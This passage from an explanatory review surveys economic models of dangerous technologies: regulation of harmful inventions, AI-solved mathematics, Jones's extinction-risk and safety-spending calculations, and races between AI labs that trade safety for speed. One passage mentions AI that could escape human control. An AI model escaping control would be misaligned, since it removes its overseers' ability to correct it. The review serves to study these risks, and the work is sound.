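But Gans found that a known harm can be a reason for a regulator to concentrate research on the leading technology instead of spreading it more evenly. Suppose each advance makes a technology worth another 10. The leading technology has advanced once, and people have discovered that it causes a harm of 15, so they should stop using it. A second advance would raise its value to 20 and make it worth using again, for a net gain of 5. A first advance on the alternative would be worth 10, but the alternative might also cause a harm of 15. If the chance of that is one in three, its expected gain is also 5. If the chance is higher, most researchers should work on the technology already known to be harmful.

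Gans then compared four policies for a technology proven to be harmful. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the existing version. A ban on use is better, although it also removes the reason to improve the technology. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because people can return to the technology if it improves enough. Making users pay for the harm after it happens does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes people more careful with the alternative, whose harm nobody has yet proved.

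This ranking holds for moderate harms. Gans notes that the case for a ban is stronger if the harm exceeds any possible benefit of the technology, and that liability works less well if the people responsible cannot pay. The case for investigating before anyone uses the technology is also stronger if researchers can discover the harm in the laboratory. With some technologies, waiting to learn from use could allow a catastrophe. In the model, users and researchers can also switch technologies at no cost, so it leaves out much of the lock-in that makes early intervention attractive.

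### Famous problems in mathematics

In mathematics, the dispute is about which results are worth pursuing. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, AI companies have committed extraordinary resources to proving theorems because they see mathematics as a step towards more general reasoning. Famous unsolved problems are useful tests for them because a solution is easy to recognise and attracts attention.

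In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems and could help mathematicians, but argued that AI companies' pursuit of such problems was harming the field.

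Their reason is that a solution matters mainly for the understanding that comes with it. Mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof, until students can learn its ideas from a textbook. The medallists complained that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians may also stop passing on the skills needed to ask new questions.

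A solved mathematical problem, like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, is a proxy for what matters, in this case understanding. When people had to find the proof themselves, they usually gained understanding on the way, so rewarding solutions also encouraged understanding. AI can produce the solution without the understanding. A company gets publicity from the solution but cannot charge anyone for the understanding, which is a public good. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares the loss to what readers miss when they search for articles online and no longer come across the interesting book on the next shelf.

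In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and argues that verified AI proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but sees no reason to expect companies to share that aim. He adds that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

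In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), Tyler Cowen writes that he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits that economists cannot yet foresee. New mathematics may likewise have uses far outside the profession, and the medallists do not estimate how these compare with the understanding that might be lost. But their complaint does not depend on AI producing too little mathematics. If Doğan is right about universities, then universities could correct part of the problem by rewarding people who explain proofs as well as those who find them.

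## 2016–2025: How fast a valuable but dangerous technology should advance

To judge whether firms develop a technology too quickly, economists need to know how quickly a social planner would develop it. Barzel's planner only had to compare the benefits of an invention with its cost. If a technology might also kill people, the planner has to weigh higher living standards against the risk of deaths.

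The Stanford economist Charles Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that a society may have good reason to become more cautious as it grows richer. (He is not the Jones who estimated the returns to research with Summers.) When people consume a lot, consuming more adds little to their well-being, but each year of life is more enjoyable and so more worth protecting.

Suppose a year of research would raise everyone's consumption by 2 percent, but might kill everyone. If people value a year of life at six years of consumption, the research is worth doing as long as the chance of disaster is below 2 percent divided by 6, or about 0.33 percent. If they become richer and value a year of life at 13 years of consumption, the limit falls to about 0.15 percent. In NBER Reporter (2013), the model appears as a game of Russian roulette, in which nearly all new ideas are beneficial but a few are deadly.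 The best growth rate may be well below what is possible, and sometimes it is zero. A planner may also move researchers towards technologies that save lives.

### When to stop running a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this reasoning to an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, about five times the usual American growth rate. Each year also carries a 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. The planner chooses only how many years to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and danger come at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

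Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in all later years by the growth rate, g. It also creates a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. The planner should therefore continue until:

**v = g/δ**

The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner stops when that ratio, v, reaches 10. How long this takes depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the table,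 c is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Consumption when v = 10 | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should run the AI only while v is at most 5. Because v is already 6, the planner never starts it, whatever the value of γ. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", though both are reasonable guesses. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

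People with different incomes would also make different choices. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. Even at a 2 percent risk, this person would want to run the AI until their consumption had risen by 71 percent. By the same logic, rich people should be especially cautious. In slides for a talk in July 2025, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk.

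Owners of AI companies may also expect larger gains than other people. Suppose an owner also starts with v at 6, but their consumption would grow by 30 percent a year. At a 2 percent risk, the owner would run the AI until v reached 15, although the planner would not run it at all. The owner could make this choice while accepting that the AI might kill them too.

### Why longer lives change the answer

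In a second model, Jones's planner chooses once whether to use AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, but there is a one-time risk that everyone dies. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

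| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. If death counts as 0 and a year of life today counts as 6, a year of infinite consumption counts as only 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise never grow would accept a risk of up to one in seven to reach the ceiling. Ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the limit to one in 14, or 7.1 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the danger rises with consumption. When γ is above 1, the model's planner tolerates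 very little risk, however fast the economy grows.

The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. The planner discounts future years by 1 percent a year for impatience and another 1 percent for the chance of dying, so a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. The planner would therefore accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything in exchange for the longer lives, even if AI did not raise consumption.

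Caring more about the future makes the planner less willing to risk extinction for wealth but more willing to risk it for longer lives. When γ is 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent.

The main objection to the model is that it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people disagree, and their view would justify lower limits. He also points out that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk.

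A planner who would accept a large risk may still prefer to wait. Suppose AI would halve the death rate but leave consumption unchanged, and the risk of extinction from using it is 20 percent now but would be 5 percent in ten years. Using AI now is worth 53 discounted years of life and never using it is worth 50, but waiting ten years is worth 61. Some people would die during the wait, but the lower risk more than makes up for that loss.

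### Adopting a technology while its dangers are unknown

Jones assumes that the planner knows the risk from the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead asked how fast industries should switch to a new technology when no one yet knows whether it has seriously harmful uses. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, and its potential harm grows with its abilities. If the harm appears, the planner wants industries to return to the old technology, but some cannot. For example, schools might be unable to stop students from using language models even after the harm to learning became clear.

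In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the harm appears after 20 years on average. If no harm appears, the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The planner therefore introduces the technology first in industries where misuse would do the least harm, and adds others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

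If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes being stuck with a harmful version much worse. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year. A net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71, if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, if it grows by 3.8 percent. Waiting a year sacrifices only that year's benefit. The planner is cautious only because some choices are irreversible, not because it is averse to risk.

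The result applies when the harm would exceed everything the new technology produces in an industry. If the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6 percent, the two losses would be worth 29 and 45 instead of 71 and 500.

Because companies would bear only part of the harm, they adopt too soon and possibly in the wrong order. Suppose AI-written disinformation would do 5 units of harm to society, of which a social media company would bear only 1, while misuse of AI in a factory would do 2 units of harm, all borne by the factory's owner. The planner would want the factory to adopt AI first, but the social media company will adopt sooner because it has less to lose.

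A single tax on every user of AI could delay both companies, but it could not change the order in which they adopt it. It can produce the best result only if the industries that would harm society most would also suffer the most themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a separate tax for each industry, which would require detailed knowledge of the harms. They also consider barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until it looks safe enough, which is less precise than separate taxes but can change the order of adoption.

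### Learning about harm by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does harm of 30 in each. Its expected value is then −0.5 per period, so without any chance to learn, the planner would reject it. If everyone uses it in the first period, the planner discovers whether it is harmful. If only half use it, the planner has a 50 percent chance of discovering any harm. Ignoring discounting, the choices have these expected values:

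| Choice in the first period | Expected value over both periods |
|---|---:|
| Everyone adopts and can switch back | 6 |
| Everyone adopts and cannot switch back | −1 |
| Half adopt and cannot switch back | 1 |
| Nobody adopts, but a laboratory is certain to find any harm | 6.5 |

When people can switch back, finding out whether the technology is safe is worth an average loss of 0.5 in the first period. When they cannot, a partial trial is better than either full adoption or none. But if a reliable laboratory is available, waiting is best, because no one has to suffer harm for others to learn.

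Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and other physical products but less well for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. For example, a short trial of AI in schools might show that it demotivates students but not whether they learn more once teachers have adapted. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which governments can still respond to after they appear, rather than with catastrophes. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention experiments in a few industries as a possible extension of their model.

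### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

These models treat a world without the new technology as safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out that existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, may already be dangerous. If so, halting technological development is not safe, because even a small yearly risk will almost certainly lead to a catastrophe if it lasts long enough.

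The hazard is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development with a hazard of 1 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is 61 percent. If faster growth shortens the stage to 25 years, the chance rises to 78 percent.

Faster growth can improve the chance of long-term survival even if it makes the world more dangerous at first. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent today and rising. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it to about 0.12 percent, but the world would skip ten years of danger. The chance of long-term survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

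This works only if later technology is eventually much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this for a reason similar to Jones's in 2016. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise while a society is fairly poor and then fall as it becomes rich. In their main model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, the planner never gives up enough consumption to prevent an eventual catastrophe. In an earlier version of the argument, Aschenbrenner also says that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon becomes less productive.

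The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the world will make 100 risky discoveries, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10 percent whether the discoveries take ten years or fifty, so speed makes no difference. This assumption is implicit in Jones's models. But if hurrying doubles the risk of each discovery, the total rises to about 18 percent.

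Better safety policy could partly offset the danger of hurrying. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. They consider this realistic for testing wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

They also emphasise that their main result is about speeding up all technologies together. If the dangerous ones speed up while the means of controlling them arrive no sooner, the chance of survival can fall, even to zero. The argument is therefore hard to use in defence of a race to build more powerful AI, unless that AI would improve safety at least as quickly. It is also not an argument against regulation, since growth helps in the model partly by leading to stricter safety policies sooner.

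The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments will eventually regulate well, and acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse the result.

### How much to spend on safety

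A planner can also try to make a dangerous technology safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income, s, people should spend on reducing the risk. The best share satisfies:

**s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. As a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that it is 0.01 and that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over two decades. American policymakers value an average person's life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three numbers gives a rough lower bound:

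**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

In the July slides, Jones got the same 1.8 percent by assuming that the risk was ten times smaller and the spending ten times more effective. The calculation is only a rough guide, partly because effectiveness changes with the amount spent.

The full model starts with a 1 percent risk that materialises after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's entire national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. This would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

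| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's income removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
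| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

A larger risk or a higher value of life justifies more spending, because people have more to protect. When spending is more effective, each dollar is more useful, but fewer dollars are enough to remove most of the risk. The best amount to spend is therefore below the baseline when spending is either much less or much more effective. If the danger comes later, people can spread the spending over more years and spend less in each.

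Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of national income and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large spending on AI safety seem less strange, but he admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

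In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, it would be best to spend nothing if either the initial risk were 0.1 percent or spending were only a fifth as effective. The effectiveness of AI safety spending is therefore as important as the size of the risk, but Jones had no measurements of it and assumed a range. Even if large spending is worthwhile, a year's national income may not buy as much safety as the model assumes, because money cannot immediately produce experienced researchers or reliable tests.

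## 2016–2026: Races between AI developers that share one risk

A social planner can wait whenever waiting makes AI safer, but if a company waits, a rival may go ahead first. Firms in Loury's patent race had the same problem, although a losing firm gave up only the prize and the money it had spent. If AI could cause a catastrophe, the losers would also suffer from the winner's mistakes, however careful they had been.

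### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

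Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams, it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely. The two effects balance when:

**s = µ/(en)**

Five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 therefore choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving enmity halves the gain from beating a rival and lowers the chance of disaster to 20 percent. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1. When µ is higher, ability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

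| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and therefore has less reason to make its own AI safe. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

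When every team's capability is public, the race can also become more dangerous, because a team just ahead of its nearest rival has to give up most of its safety precautions to stay ahead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced this result to the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. If luck also affects who wins, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery, Park and Trager also modelled races in which losing teams can cause disasters. This usually raises the risk, partly because weaker teams cut more corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

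Economists also disagree about how the number of teams affects the risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that two competitors are enough to create the danger, and that additional ones make the race less reckless. In that model, all competitors take the same amount of risk, even if some value winning less, and only the most reckless one determines how high that risk can be.

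### Racing for something with negative value

A year later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) used a different model and reached the more familiar conclusion that a race with more competitors is more dangerous. In the model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays success. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

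The model also has a critical market size, beyond which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. In a simple example, the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, but there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 100. All firms are equally likely to be first.

| Number of firms | Expected gain from winning safely | Expected loss from disaster | Expected value to each firm |
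|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 23 | 30 | −7 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | −12 |

Three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue gives up its chance of winning and still expects to lose 30 from a disaster, so it prefers to stay, where it expects to lose 7. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the full model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, so extra competitors reduce the value of AGI in two ways.

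This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, invest billions in AI and ask for rules that bind everyone. The same behaviour would make sense if they expected regulation to burden smaller competitors more, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical size.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. When firms are few, they may use part of the extra resources to make AGI safer. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry, although it would help in a crowded one.

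### Why a larger catastrophe may not stop the race

It seems natural that companies would stop if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that its size may make no difference to the decision to go first. Imagine two developers who are ready to release AGI. The first to release it gains 100 if it is safe, but there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them D:

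**Release first: 80 − 0.2D**

**Let the rival release first: −0.2D**

Going first is better by 80 whatever the value of D, because D cancels out. If D is 1,000, the developer who goes first expects to lose 120, and the other expects to lose 200. Tan therefore doubts that smaller disasters would serve as a warning, since they leave the prize unchanged.

Tan also reports an opposite result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which a severe enough catastrophe makes restraint stable. In the example, a developer who expects the rival to hold back gets 0 by waiting and 80 − 0.2D by releasing, so waiting is better once D exceeds 400. The two results differ because the developers' expectations of each other differ. A small disaster could still slow the race if it convinced developers that their rivals, or the governments regulating them, had become more cautious.

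### How long a lab would wait

These models explain why companies hurry, but not how much. Gan calculates how much three AI companies, or labs, would hurry during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

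Delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new capability arrives, but it also means the labs run each dangerous model for longer. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At racing speed, it is 8.3 percent, or 0.083. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. Subtracting 0.083 from that total lowers the chance to about 73 percent.

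A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if:

**Value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much less a gain is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Contest sensitivity, or how much a head start improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership | 0.075 |
| π | The prize for leadership, as a share of everything the labs would have at the end | 0.5 |

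Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

By delaying for a month, a lab loses 0.25 percent of its expected gain to discounting. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, or another 2.5 percent. But a lab that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by delaying together. The value of a month therefore has to be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will wait. Gan divides this hurdle into three parts:

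| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---:|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality: each lab ignores the safety its delay gives the others | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π = 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 | 7.50 |
| **Total** | | **8.25** |

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. No lab's chance of winning changes and the full reduction in hazard is counted, so another month of delay is worthwhile if its value is at least 0.25 percent. The next table compares the two extremes with cases that remove only one cause of racing.

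| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. The cut has to be this deep because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab does its later research with many more chips. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best rule would limit research to 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

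### What makes the labs race

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from ending the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it from 75 to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction.

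The answer depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. The contest gives a lab 2.5 percent for each month it saves. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs a reduction three times as large, or 7.5 percent, to outweigh this. If labs counted all of the hazard, the contest would add only 2.5 to the required reduction. Two-thirds of the contest's apparent effect therefore depends on labs also ignoring one another's danger. Gan gives an average of 65 percent over the two orders, but averaging does not separate the causes.

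The numbers are also scenario assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that produces that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

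If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for racing labs falls to 1.7 percent a month. The common rule then prevents only 21 percentage points of risk, and the contest accounts for 69 or 20 percent of that, depending on the order. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs race even faster than Gan assumed, so their speed in the model could be explained without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but this is a judgement about the scenario.

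The common rule is best for the three labs, not for society. It leaves out customers' gains from having better AI sooner, which would justify less delay, and the harm to everyone who does not own a lab, which would justify more. Jones's calculations suggest that these gains to customers could be large if AI lengthened people's lives.

### Publishing findings and holding back alone

If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the incentive to race would disappear without any limit on research. The hazard externality would disappear too, because all the labs would advance together. A lab that did less research would delay everyone slightly, and its own loss from discounting and its gain in safety would shrink in the same proportion. It would therefore weigh the two as it would under the common rule, with a hurdle of 0.25 percent. Barzel's racing firms slowed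 down for a related reason when other people received part of the benefit.

In practice, publication is much less complete. A lab that uses an open-weight model privately for months before releasing it has a lead during that time, and labs keep some research secret indefinitely. Foreign competitors can also read what the labs publish, which Gan's model leaves out.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If only one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The Harris School's account of the AGI model is more hopeful, because rivals also slow down when a lab convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps even if it loses, and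 speed up if the prize is smaller.

Requiring every lab to devote more of its computing power to safety would not be enough either. In Gan's model, if all labs raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the labs' speed. Labs in this model choose one pace and keep to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two firms respond to each other as the race goes on.

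### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. Because many AI products share underlying models, each firm can also learn about its own product from what happens to its rival's.

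In the following example, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with equal probability. The market for safe products is worth 100 in each of two periods. In the first case, private tests reveal nothing, an unsafe release costs the industry 170, and a firm that releases first keeps 60 percent of the market when its rival enters. In the second case, private tests reveal everything, an unsafe release costs the industry 120, and the first firm keeps 90 percent.

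| Expected profit of one firm | Tests reveal nothing | Tests reveal everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both release now | 7.5 | 20 |
| It releases now and its rival waits | −5 | 35 |
| It waits and its rival releases now | 20 | 5 |
| Both wait | 0 | 25 |

When tests reveal nothing, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. So both wait, no one learns whether the products are safe, and each firm gives up the 7.5 it could expect if both released. When tests reveal everything, each firm does better by releasing now, although both would earn more if they tested first.

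Choi and colleagues found that premature release is more likely when the first firm has a larger advantage and the two technologies are more alike. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting longer than is best for their joint profit. When the chance is high enough, neither firm releases in the first period, which is best for their joint profit. Even when waiting lowers joint profit, it may be best for society if outsiders would bear most of the harm.

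A firm benefits from waiting only if it can survive its rival's experiment. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing its product, so the other firm can still act on what it learns. Tan assumes that the catastrophe ruins both developers, so the one that waits gains nothing from the lesson. Firms might therefore be patient about products that could give bad medical advice and still race towards AI that could escape human control.

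### When customers punish mistakes

For ordinary errors, competition may also lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled competing businesses that pay for access to the same language model, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can pay for extra training for the chatbot, and fewer mistakes lower the agency's costs and help it take customers from other agencies.

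This is business stealing, which led firms in a patent race to spend too much on speed. Here it leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. If there are five firms whose products are halfway between completely different and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given saving from fewer accidents is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. The firms still spend slightly less on safety than would be best for themselves and their customers together. Adding more firms can also reduce each firm's spending on safety, because each sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents.

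The company that supplies the language model may invest too little in safety, even though its safety work protects every agency. It negotiates separately with each agency and receives only part of what that work is worth to them. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety, but they cannot do so through separate negotiations.

Tsoy's result does not contradict Gan's, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. A lab with a better chatbot gains an advantage over its rivals, whereas a lower risk of catastrophe protects every lab equally.

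### An experiment with paired competitors

These theories are difficult to test on AI companies because researchers cannot assign some companies to a race and others to a market without one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology.

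In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

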